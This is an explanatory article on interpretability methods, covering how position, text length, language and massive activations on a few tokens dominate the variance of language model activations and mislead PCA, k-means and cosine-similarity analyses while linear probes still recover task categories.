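# What Dominates the Variance of Language Model Activations: Position, Length, Language and Format Versus Task Categories

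## Activations, variance and why a category can be readable without being large

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each stage of its computation, it produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Researchers study activations to find out what a model has computed about its input, such as whether a sentence is true or what kind of task a prompt sets. Much of this work begins with variance, which describes how widely the activations spread around their average, and in which directions. The directions with the most spread often have little to do with the property being studied. A text's language, length and layout, a token's position, and the presence of a few special tokens can all change activations more than a change of task does.

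A nuisance factor is a property of the input that changes activations but is not the category under study. Language is a nuisance factor for someone who wants to tell arithmetic prompts from history prompts, but it is the category under study for someone who asks how a model handles Finnish. A task category is a human label for what a text asks for or is about, such as translation, arithmetic or deductive reasoning. Models are trained to predict the next token without these labels, so the labels may not match the largest differences among the activations.

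### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the vectors as a residual stream, which is a running total for each token. The total starts as the token's embedding, and each layer takes its input from the total through a linear map and adds its output to it. Most work on this subject uses activations from the residual stream at a chosen layer.

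Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. If an early layer adds a large vector to every French token, that vector may well still be there twenty layers later, alongside the smaller vectors that later layers add for the task.

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer. To get one vector per text, a researcher has to pool them, usually by averaging or by keeping only the last token's activation. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, for example, Klein (2026) averaged the residual stream over all tokens except special ones, at seven depths in each of two models, then repeated the analysis on one model with the last token alone. Pooling favours some factors over others. An average keeps what all the tokens share, such as their language, and dilutes what only one or two carry.

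### PCA, k-means and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component or PC1. It then finds the direction at right angles to PC1 with the most remaining variance, and so on. People often use it to plot data with thousands of dimensions in two. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, 2025) note that PCA assumes variance corresponds to meaningful structure, and warn that a few vectors of unusual length can obscure the structure among the rest.

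K-means clustering sorts activations into k groups, aiming to minimise the total squared distance between activations and their group's centre. It places k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Because the total spread of the data is fixed, minimising the spread within clusters also maximises the spread between them, so k-means has much the same objective as PCA. *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* shows that the principal components are the solution to the k-means problem if cluster membership can take any value on a continuous scale instead of being all or nothing. In practice, 2-means (k-means with k = 2) tends to split the data according to position along PC1.

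Unlike PCA and k-means, which use no labels, a probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. Training sets the weights and can give a large weight to a coordinate that hardly varies, which is why a probe can find things that PCA and k-means miss.

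### The variance share of a factor

To call a factor large or small, one needs a measure. Take a set of activations $x_i$ with overall mean $\mu$, and a factor that sorts them into groups. Group $g$ has $n_g$ members and mean $\mu_g$. The variance share of the factor is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g\,\lVert \mu_g-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the total squared distance of all activations from the overall mean. The numerator is what that total would be if every activation equaled its group's mean. Their ratio is the share of variance the grouping explains. It is 0 when all the groups have the same mean and 1 when all activations within each group are identical.

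*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) used group means of this kind. It took 400,000 sentences, each in three languages, and averaged the embeddings of each language into a centroid. Although the sentences had the same content in every language, distances to the centroids showed three clear language clusters, with some overlap at layer 8 and much less at layer 16.

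Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure the same quantity by regression. They predict each activation from the value of a feature and report the fraction of variance the prediction explains (the R²). When the feature is a set of discrete groups, the best prediction is the group mean, so the two definitions agree. They fit the regression on one set of examples and score it on another, which seems a sensible precaution. On a single set, the formula can't give a negative result, and it overstates the variance explained by factors with many groups. If 500 activations are randomly assigned to fifty meaningless groups, the groups will explain about 10% of the variance on average.

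It is tempting to read a variance share as a fact about a model. It is just as much a fact about the dataset, the layer and the choice of tokens. A corpus in one language has a single language group, whose mean is the overall mean, so its language share is exactly zero however sharply the model separates languages. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give some striking figures for PC1:

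- In Pythia-160M, a small open model, PC1 has 5% of the variance at the embedding, about 93% at layers 3 to 5, and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model it stays between roughly 4% and 5% throughout.
- At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text takes PC1 from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the same step takes it from 99.9% to 99.7%.
- At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 has 88% when the text comes in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512, and 33% when the texts are joined into contexts of 2,049 tokens.

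Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, cause the very high figures. These figures are included only to show how much a share of variance can change while the model stays the same.

The scale of each dimension also matters. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides each dimension of the hidden states of words by its standard deviation before splitting the states into parts for the item, its class and the interaction of the two. Without that step, a few dimensions with very high variance would dominate the result.

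### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first encodes a nuisance factor, say language, and equals +10 for English and −10 for French. The second encodes the task category and equals +1 for arithmetic and −1 for history, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. English and French are equally common, as are arithmetic and history, and for now we assume that language and task are independent.

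The language coordinate has a variance of 100, and the category coordinate has a variance of 1.01, of which noise contributes 0.01. Language therefore accounts for 100/101.01, or 99.0%, of the total variance, and the category coordinate accounts for 1.0%. PC1 points along the language coordinate. In 2-means, a split by language leaves an average squared distance of 1.01 to the nearest centre, while a split by category leaves 100.01, so the best pair of clusters is English and French. Those clusters match the category half the time, which is no better than chance. An unlucky start can leave the algorithm stuck on the worse split, which is one reason people run it several times and keep the best result.

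A probe can avoid this problem by giving language a weight of zero and setting its threshold at zero on the category coordinate. Each class mean is then ten standard deviations from the threshold, so errors almost never happen.

A category's variance share depends on the gap between its classes relative to the spread of the data in all directions, while its readability depends on that gap relative to the noise along the direction the probe picks. The variance share is therefore a very poor predictor of whether a probe will work. For example, raising the noise from 0.1 to 1 lowers the probe's accuracy to 84%, but the category's variance share stays at about 1%.

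Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and none of them has to be reserved for language. This makes little difference to PCA, 2-means or a linear probe. Rotating the whole cloud of points preserves every distance, so PCA and 2-means give the same answer in rotated form, and a linear probe works equally well with its weights rotated to match.

However, changing the composition of the corpus changes the variance shares a great deal, even when the model stays the same. If 99% of the texts are English, the language share falls from 99% to about 80%. If there are no French texts, the language share falls to zero, the category's share rises to 99%, and 2-means separates arithmetic from history perfectly.

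In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, Chang (1983) challenged the then-common practice of keeping only the largest principal components before clustering. Chang proved, for a mixture of two normal distributions, that components with more variance do not necessarily hold more of the distance between the two groups. In one of Chang's examples, the largest and smallest components carried the information that separated the groups.

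Trained networks produce gaps of this kind without anyone building them in. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a small MLP on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new examples for both, but in its next-to-last layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, which followed the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components before accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance. This was a toy network rather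 than a language model.

### Swamping and masquerading

In the worked example, the model represents whether the task is arithmetic or history, but a researcher who sees only two clean clusters, for English and French, might conclude that it does not. In this failure, called swamping, a larger nuisance hides a category that is present and readable. Subtracting the mean of each language group, a simple way of regressing out the nuisance, would reveal the category here.

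Suppose instead that language and task agree in 90% of cases, with most arithmetic questions in English and most history questions in French. The best pair of clusters is still English and French, for the same reason as before. But the clusters now match the task labels 90% of the time, and a researcher who compares the two would probably be pleased with the result. This is masquerading, in which a nuisance variable is mistaken for the category. It seems the more dangerous of the two failures, because researchers are more likely to recheck a disappointing result than a 90% match.

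| | Language and task unrelated | Language and task agree in 90% of cases | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share of language | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Variance share of the category | 1.0% | 64% | 99.0% |
| 2-means clusters that match the category | 50% | 90% | about 100% |
| Accuracy of a threshold on the category coordinate | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The jump in the category's share from 1% to 64% is somewhat suspect, because the category coordinate has not changed. Since nine in ten arithmetic questions are in English, their average now sits at +8 on the language coordinate, and the formula attributes that distance to the category. The shares of language and category now add up to more than 160%. Lampinen and colleagues note in a footnote that when features are correlated, the measure can count the same variance for both. They avoided this by making their features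 statistically independent, but features are rarely independent in data collected without that control.

Agreement of around 90% is plausible. In a collection of online biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women, so any method that sorted those texts by gender would look like a fairly good detector of occupation.

One way to check whether clusters follow task or a nuisance variable such as language is to look only at the cases where the two predict different clusters. In the example, these are the French arithmetic questions and the English history questions, and the clusters put all of them on the wrong side. Another way is to use a crossed design, a dataset with equal numbers of every combination of language and task. Clusters that follow language then match the task labels only 50% of the time.

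Swamping is less of a risk for probes, but masquerading can affect them too. Perhaps the simplest linear probe uses the difference between the two class means as its weights. When language and task are unrelated, this difference is 0 on the language coordinate and 2 on the category coordinate, and the probe works perfectly. In the 90% corpus, the values are 16 and 2, so the probe sorts by language and gets 90% of cases right, even though the category coordinate alone would have let it get nearly all of them right.

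A probe can separate a category perfectly and still respond to a nuisance variable. Klein shows this by letting the category T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and comparing the score T with the score T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Both scores rank every case with T = 1 above every case with T = 0, so no measure based on ranking can distinguish them, but the second score also changes with N. In the worked example, a probe that adds 0.05 times the language coordinate to the category coordinate still makes almost no errors on any of the three corpora. Yet translating a question from French into English, without changing the task, moves the probe's score by half the distance between arithmetic and history.

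## A few tokens with extreme values

In the worked example, language hid the task because it moved activations ten times as far as the task did. In many real models, the largest differences come instead from a few tokens, often just the first token of each text, whose activations have a norm (the length of the vector) tens or hundreds of times that of the others. These long vectors point in nearly the same direction whatever the text is about, so PC1 does little more than separate them from the rest.

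The norm comes from massive activations, the extreme coordinate values mentioned earlier. In this term, "activation" means a single number, not a token's whole vector. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual definition, in which a model has massive activations if the largest absolute value in its residual stream exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median absolute value. Massive activations typically occur at first tokens, delimiters such as full stops, and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

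The cut-offs are rules of thumb. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* that they fail for small models. In Pythia-14M the largest value is well below 100 and only 83 times the median, yet the plot of values by layer has the same sharp spike as in larger Pythia models, where the ratio reaches 2,350 (1.4B) and 3,200 (12B). Some bigger models have no massive activations; Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo-2-7B.

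Where the values occur, they barely depend on the text. Owen and colleagues replaced them, in running models, with averages computed from other texts. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed at 5.13. Setting the values to zero instead ruins some models.

### How an early layer writes them

The extreme values come mainly from MLPs in early layers. In Llama, Qwen and similar models, each MLP starts from a copy of the token's vector that the model has rescaled, so that its coordinates have a root mean square of about 1. With $h$ for this rescaled vector, the MLP computes

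$$y = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right)$$

Two matrices each turn $h$ into a longer list of numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The third matrix turns the products back into a vector of the original size, which the model adds to the residual stream. Since the formula multiplies two quantities that both grow with $h$, doubling a large entry of $h$ can roughly quadruple the output.

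Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced how the extreme values arise in Llama-3.2-1B, using texts of five random tokens. The values first appeared in the MLP of the second layer. In one example the first token was a Czech word, and when its vector entered that MLP, coordinate 894 was 8.8 and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894. The MLP's output had massive activations only for the first token. Massive activations in this model can reach about 400.

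To check that coordinate 894 was the trigger, the researchers fed the MLP random vectors that corresponded to no text. The MLP produced massive activations when a vector's largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. This happens because, for a large input at coordinate 894, one of the MLP's 8,192 intermediate units has 99.98% of the total squared weight, which makes the output close to a multiple of a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$. That column has a few very large entries, so the same few coordinates spike together each time, in almost the same proportions.

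Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a similar account of Llama 2 7B, except that the trigger is a direction spread over many coordinates. If SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged, as they assume, each spiking output coordinate is roughly a large constant times the square of the input's projection onto that direction. Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption, which they found to hold approximately in only one of six models. The disagreement matters for predicting the values from the weights, but it matters less here because in both accounts the MLP squares a fairly modest signal and writes the result in a fixed direction.

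The first token probably sets this off partly because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In every text, the first token attends only to itself and so misses the mixing that makes later tokens differ from one another. This token does not have to be a special marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which puts no marker in front of the text. The first token in that model's input, whatever word it is, behaves like the others until layer 7, where the rescaling step enlarges it more than the other tokens and the MLP amplifies it further, to hundreds of times its previous size. After that layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

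Once written, the values stay in the residual stream, which is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' description of it. Sun and colleagues followed them through several models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer writes them, and the MLP of the second-to-last layer cancels them by writing similar values with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers write the extreme values. Delisle and Tan identified the same two MLPs by looking for those whose outputs have the largest component along PC1 at the middle of the model.

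Owen and colleagues list Phi-2 and OPT as models in which the extreme values build up gradually over many layers rather than in a single jump. In Falcon-2-11B, the values build up in several steps.

### Attention sinks

In attention, the model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, then gives the token a weighted sum of the same tokens' value vectors. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. An attention sink is a token that gets a large part of the weight although it carries little meaning.

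Massive activations make sinks easy to build because the model rescales vectors before attention. Suppose a vector has 2,048 coordinates, with one at 400 and the rest around 0.1. Its root mean square is about 8.8, so rescaling turns the 400 into about 45 and shrinks the rest to about 0.01. If the large value were 800, it would still end up at about 45. Attention therefore receives nearly the same input from the first token of every text and computes nearly the same key. Training can then give a head queries that match this key.

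A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case the head can put its weight on a sink token and add very little, because the value vectors of sink tokens are close to zero, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. According to Owen and colleagues, this small addition is nearly identical for every receiving token. An identical addition shifts the mean of the activations without increasing their variance, so the variance along PC1 must come mostly from the sink token's own activation.

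The link between the two phenomena is causal, at least in existing models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received an average attention weight of at least 0.3. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, 85% to 100% of heads had a sink. They then removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models place before the text. The BOS token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the proportion of heads with a sink fell to zero.

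Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks can occur separately. They suppressed massive activations by changing where a model normalizes its vectors, and the sinks remained. They also report that suppressing either one doesn't make the model worse at predicting text. This is compatible with the earlier result. A model trained with the usual design uses massive activations to form its sinks, so removing them breaks the sinks, but a model trained with a different design can form sinks without them. If this explanation is right, the dominance of PC1 is a side effect of one popular architecture, and future models might not have it.

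### Why so few tokens can set PC1

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long vector is enough to dominate a whole text. Let $x_0$ be the activation of the first token, $M$ its squared norm, and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of $R$ that lies along the direction of $x_0$. If $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections that the tokens have on any one direction, then

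$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}, \qquad c=\frac{M}{R}$$

This holds because the best direction must do at least as well as the direction of $x_0$, along which the first token contributes all of $M$ and the other tokens contribute $\alpha R$.

In a text of 128 tokens where the first has 100 times the norm of each of the others, $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 127 (in units of an ordinary token's squared norm), so $c$ is about 79. Even if the other tokens are all orthogonal to the first, one direction accounts for at least 98.7% of the total squared norm.

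This forces down the matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread over directions. If direction $j$ has a fraction $p_j$ of the total, the entropy is $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. In the example, the entropy can be at most about 0.18 bits, whereas 128 tokens spread evenly over 128 directions would have 7 bits. Measurements on Pythia-410M agree almost exactly with the bound in the middle layers, where the first token has a large norm. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS token's norm correlate at about −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the experiment on Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

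The theorem gives some reason to doubt that the low entropy of middle layers is a sign that models compress the text there. The other 127 tokens in the example could be spread over as many directions as before, and the entropy of all the tokens together would still be close to zero. Other researchers had taken the low entropy as a sign of compression, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also describe these layers as a phase of compression.

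The theorem concerns sums of squares around zero, whereas PCA first subtracts the mean. The result is much the same. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the tokens sit together at distance $L$ from the centre of the others, and that the variance within each group, summed over all coordinates, is $s^2$. The direction between the groups then has a variance share of at least

$$\frac{f(1-f)L^2}{f(1-f)L^2+s^2}$$

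If one token in a hundred is extreme, the extreme tokens need to be only about ten times as far from the centre as ordinary tokens typically are ($L = 10s$) to account for half the variance.

The fraction $f$ depends on how the researcher splits the text into contexts. With one extreme token per context and $L = 30s$, the formula gives 87% for contexts of 128 tokens, 64% for 512 and 31% for 2,049, close to Delisle and Tan's 88%, 67% and 33% for Pythia-160M. The fit is partly luck, because the distance of 30 was chosen to match the first figure and the first token is not the only extreme one in that model. But the calculation shows that PC1 can lose most of its share simply because first tokens are rarer in longer contexts.

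### What happens when the extreme tokens are left out

Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 at the middle layer of several models after leaving out certain tokens. The texts were Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens, averaging about 77 in the GPT-2 run. For two models, they repeated the measurement without the BOS token that the software normally adds.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | First position left out | Special tokens left out too |
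|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its BOS token, PC1 dominates almost entirely because of one token per text. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out that token hardly reduces PC1's dominance, so other tokens further into the text must have extreme values too.

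The BOS token has opposite effects in Llama and Gemma. When Llama's input includes a BOS token, the extreme values occur only on that token, and excluding it from the analysis removes them. Without a BOS token, they occur on ordinary tokens, and not just on the first. Gemma-2-2B has a dominant PC1 only when the BOS token is present. Two papers could therefore report very different PC1 results for the same model because of whether their software adds a BOS token by default.

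Gemma's middle figure, 66.7%, is odd because, if the BOS token is the cause, leaving out the first position should have removed its effect. "First position" probably means the first slot in the array, and the software pads short texts at the front, which pushes the BOS token to a later slot. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens, more texts needed padding, and leaving out the first slot had no effect.

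Selecting tokens by norm avoids this problem. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped every token with more than five times the median norm. At layer 7, this removed 0.8% of the tokens and reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 18, removing a similar fraction reduced it from 99.1% to 2.5%. The exact cut-off made no difference at those two layers, but it mattered at layer 30, where the extreme tokens stand out less. There, a cut-off of ten times the median reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, while a cut-off of twenty times left it at 75%.

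Norm works so well because PC1 is almost a measure of norm. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's norm and its position along PC1, ignoring sign, is above 0.999, and this holds separately for first tokens and later tokens. High-norm tokens are rare in all the models where Delisle and Tan counted them, making up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

Averaging over tokens does not remove an extreme value. A value of 3,000 on the first token still adds 150 to the average of a 20-token text, which may be far more than the average in any other coordinate. Using only the last token avoids this, unless that token also has an extreme value, as a full stop can.

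### Across layers and during training

The rise and fall of massive activations explains why PC1's share changes so much with depth. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that most of the rise comes in layers 2 and 3. PC1's share is 10% after layer 0, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and about 93% after layer 3. It stays near that level until layer 6, declines to 45% at layer 10 and rebounds to 64% at layer 11, the last one, so the late layers of this model do not cancel the extreme values completely. The final normalization ends PC1's dominance by bringing all tokens to a similar norm, so that 1% or 2% of them can no longer outweigh the rest.

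Untrained copies of the model show no such rise, so the dominance develops during training, and it develops early. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that BOS tokens with large norms, low entropy and attention sinks all appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio of the largest value to the median in nine Pythia models. In the middle layers, the ratio was still rising slowly when training ended, while in the first few and last few layers it peaked early and then declined. They used only ten texts, but the ratio differed little between them because the values depend so little on the text.

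### Anisotropy and rogue coordinates

Researchers ran into extreme coordinates before anyone spoke of massive activations, while comparing words by cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors pointing in random directions would have an average cosine similarity close to 0. In language models, the average over random pairs of tokens is often far above 0, a property called anisotropy. The usual interpretation was that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

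The similarity formula is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, could calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2 and three other models, each with 768 coordinates. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and one coordinate supplied 76% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate supplied over 99%. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the largest contribution was 3%.

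A large average similarity does not imply a large variance share. If a coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, all the vectors would point in nearly the same direction, but it would not affect PCA, because subtracting the mean would leave zero. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore checked whether rogue coordinates also determine which pairs are more similar than others. They deleted the top coordinate and compared the new similarities with the old ones. For XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. For GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after the top coordinate was deleted, but only 23% after three coordinates were deleted. In these layers, cosine similarity depends largely on a few coordinates, which correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

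Rogue dimensions and massive activations overlap but can't be identical, though later papers often treat them as one phenomenon. If 1.4% of tokens are extreme, 97% of random pairs contain no extreme token, so an average similarity of 0.885 requires coordinates that are large on ordinary tokens too. Leaving out the first token would fix a PC1 that depends on massive activations, but would do little to reduce the anisotropy caused by those coordinates.

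*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested how much the choice of similarity measure matters, using nineteen encoders (models that turn a text into one vector), nineteen similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs with known answers. The score was the rank correlation between the similarities and the answers. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate had more than 1% of the total variance. This threshold divided the encoders quite cleanly, though it seems low.

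On the ten encoders below the threshold, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin, and the best alternative gained 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded encoders, cosine scored only 0.324, and the best alternative gained 0.055. The measures that beat cosine compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences. Both methods limit the influence of one huge coordinate, whereas cosine multiplies the two vectors' values on that coordinate. Across encoders, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate had 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

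Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, and most of the others had been trained specifically for comparing texts, but two exceptions suggest that crowding, rather than training, explains when the alternatives help. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite being trained for comparison, and did not help multilingual BERT, a plain language model that is not crowded. Two exceptions are thin evidence, but Parupudi also intervened directly. Deleting the top ten principal components from the crowded encoders raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while deleting ten random directions removed only 10%. On the other ten encoders, deleting the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014 on average, so their largest directions carried some of the meaning.

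## Token position and text length

Even after researchers exclude the first token, position affects the activations of every other token. These effects are far smaller than the extreme values, but pooling a text's tokens into one vector turns them into a signal of text length.

### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolate the effect of position by averaging. They take $C$ pieces of text, which they call contexts, each exactly $T$ tokens long. At a given layer, $h_{c,t}$ is the activation of the token at position $t$ in context $c$, and they write it as a sum of four vectors:

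$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

- The global mean $\mu$ is the average of all $C \times T$ activations.
- The position mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over all contexts of the activations at position $t$, minus $\mu$.
- The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of all activations in context $c$, minus $\mu$.
- The remainder $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$ is whatever is left, including most of what is specific to the token itself.

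Here is the calculation for two contexts of two tokens, with activations of a single coordinate:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Context B | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The global mean is 6, the position means are −3 and +3, and the context means are −2 and +2. The first token of context A is therefore 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, where 1 is the remainder.

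Every context has a token at every position, so this is a crossed design, and the squared lengths add up without double counting:

$$\sum_{c,t}\lVert h_{c,t}-\mu\rVert^2=C\sum_t\lVert \mathrm{pos}_t\rVert^2+T\sum_c\lVert \mathrm{ctx}_c\rVert^2+\sum_{c,t}\lVert \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}\rVert^2$$

In the example, 56 = 36 + 16 + 4, so position accounts for 64% of the variance, context for 29% and the remainder for 7%. Statisticians call this method two-way analysis of variance.

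Song and Zhong applied this method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 7B, with 6,400 contexts of 512 tokens. The position means form a smooth curve, since neighbouring positions have similar means. GPT-2's curve is a spiral when plotted on its first two principal components. In a statistical test, between 9 and 13 dimensions stood out from noise in the four models, averaged over layers. BLOOM produced a similar curve for random tokens, so the curve hardly depends on what the text means.

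The context means form clusters. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between context means is 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. Song and Zhong describe the clusters as topics, but each cluster in their plots corresponds to a single document. Passages from one document share an author, a style and a layout as well as a topic, and any of these could explain the clustering.

They also report that position and context are nearly orthogonal. In GPT-2 and BERT, the average cosine similarity between position means and context means is about 0.05, below the roughly 0.1 they give for random vectors. Subtracting the position means from these models' activations would therefore leave the context means almost intact. The similarity is higher than chance in BLOOM, at about 0.15, and in Llama 2, at 0.19 to 0.32.

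### How large the position part is

Song and Zhong summarise the size of the position part with a relative norm. Averaged over layers, it is about 0.8 for GPT-2, 0.3 for BLOOM, and between 0.07 and 0.21 for Llama 2, depending on the dataset. These figures are ratios of operator norms, so the 0.8 for GPT-2 does not mean that position makes up 80% of the variance. The operator norm of a set of vectors is the square root of the largest sum of their squared projections onto any one direction. The relative norm therefore compares the position means, along the direction where their squared projections sum to the most, with the activations along PC1. It leaves out all other directions.

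Converting one measure into the other takes two more quantities. Let $r$ be the relative norm and $w$ the variance share of PC1. Let $s$ be the stable rank of the position means, which is their total squared length divided by the part of it that lies along their best direction. It follows from the definitions that

$$\text{variance share of position}=r^2\,s\,w$$

In the middle layers of GPT-2, $r$ is about 0.98 and $s$ about 1.9. Song and Zhong don't report $w$, but they left out the first token of each context, and Delisle and Tan found that without that token, PC1 explains 3.9% of the variance in GPT-2. These values give position a variance share of about 7%. The estimate is rough because Delisle and Tan used much shorter texts, and positions probably differ more across 512 tokens than across 77. Still, a relative norm close to 1 is compatible with a variance share below 10%. Without the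 first token, GPT-2's PC1 is mostly a position direction, but it explains little of the variance.

For Llama 2, the formula gives an upper limit because $w$ cannot exceed 1. In the layers after the embedding, position accounts for at most about 5% of the variance on any of the three datasets.

That limit probably reflects extreme tokens more than position, because some of them, such as an early full stop, remain after the first token is removed. Suppose each context has one such token, always with the same huge vector and equally likely to fall at any of $k$ positions. The mean at each of those positions then contains $1/k$ of the huge vector, and the relative norm is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Llama 2's value of 0.15 on web text corresponds to a $k$ of about 45, a believable range for the first full stop. Its value of 0.22 on source code corresponds to about 20, which fits with line breaks coming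 early in code. The value of 0.06 on Wikipedia text would need about 280 positions, which is harder to explain this way.

The stable rank supports this account. In most of Llama 2's layers it is between 1.00 and 1.05 on web text, so the position means lie almost entirely along one direction, as they would if they were mainly scaled-down copies of one huge vector. Extreme tokens may also explain the overlap between position and context in this model, because they would shift both kinds of mean along the same direction. The comparison of 0.8 with 0.15 is therefore poor evidence that position matters less in Llama 2 than in GPT-2.

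### Position is easy to read

A linear probe can recover position very well, whatever share of the variance position explains. Delisle and Tan fitted regressions that predict the logarithm of a token's position from its activation at a middle layer, and tested them on separate articles. Across eight models, the full activation gave an R² between 0.92 and 0.99. PC1 alone gave 0.17 to 0.26, and the activation without PC1 gave 0.68 to 0.95.

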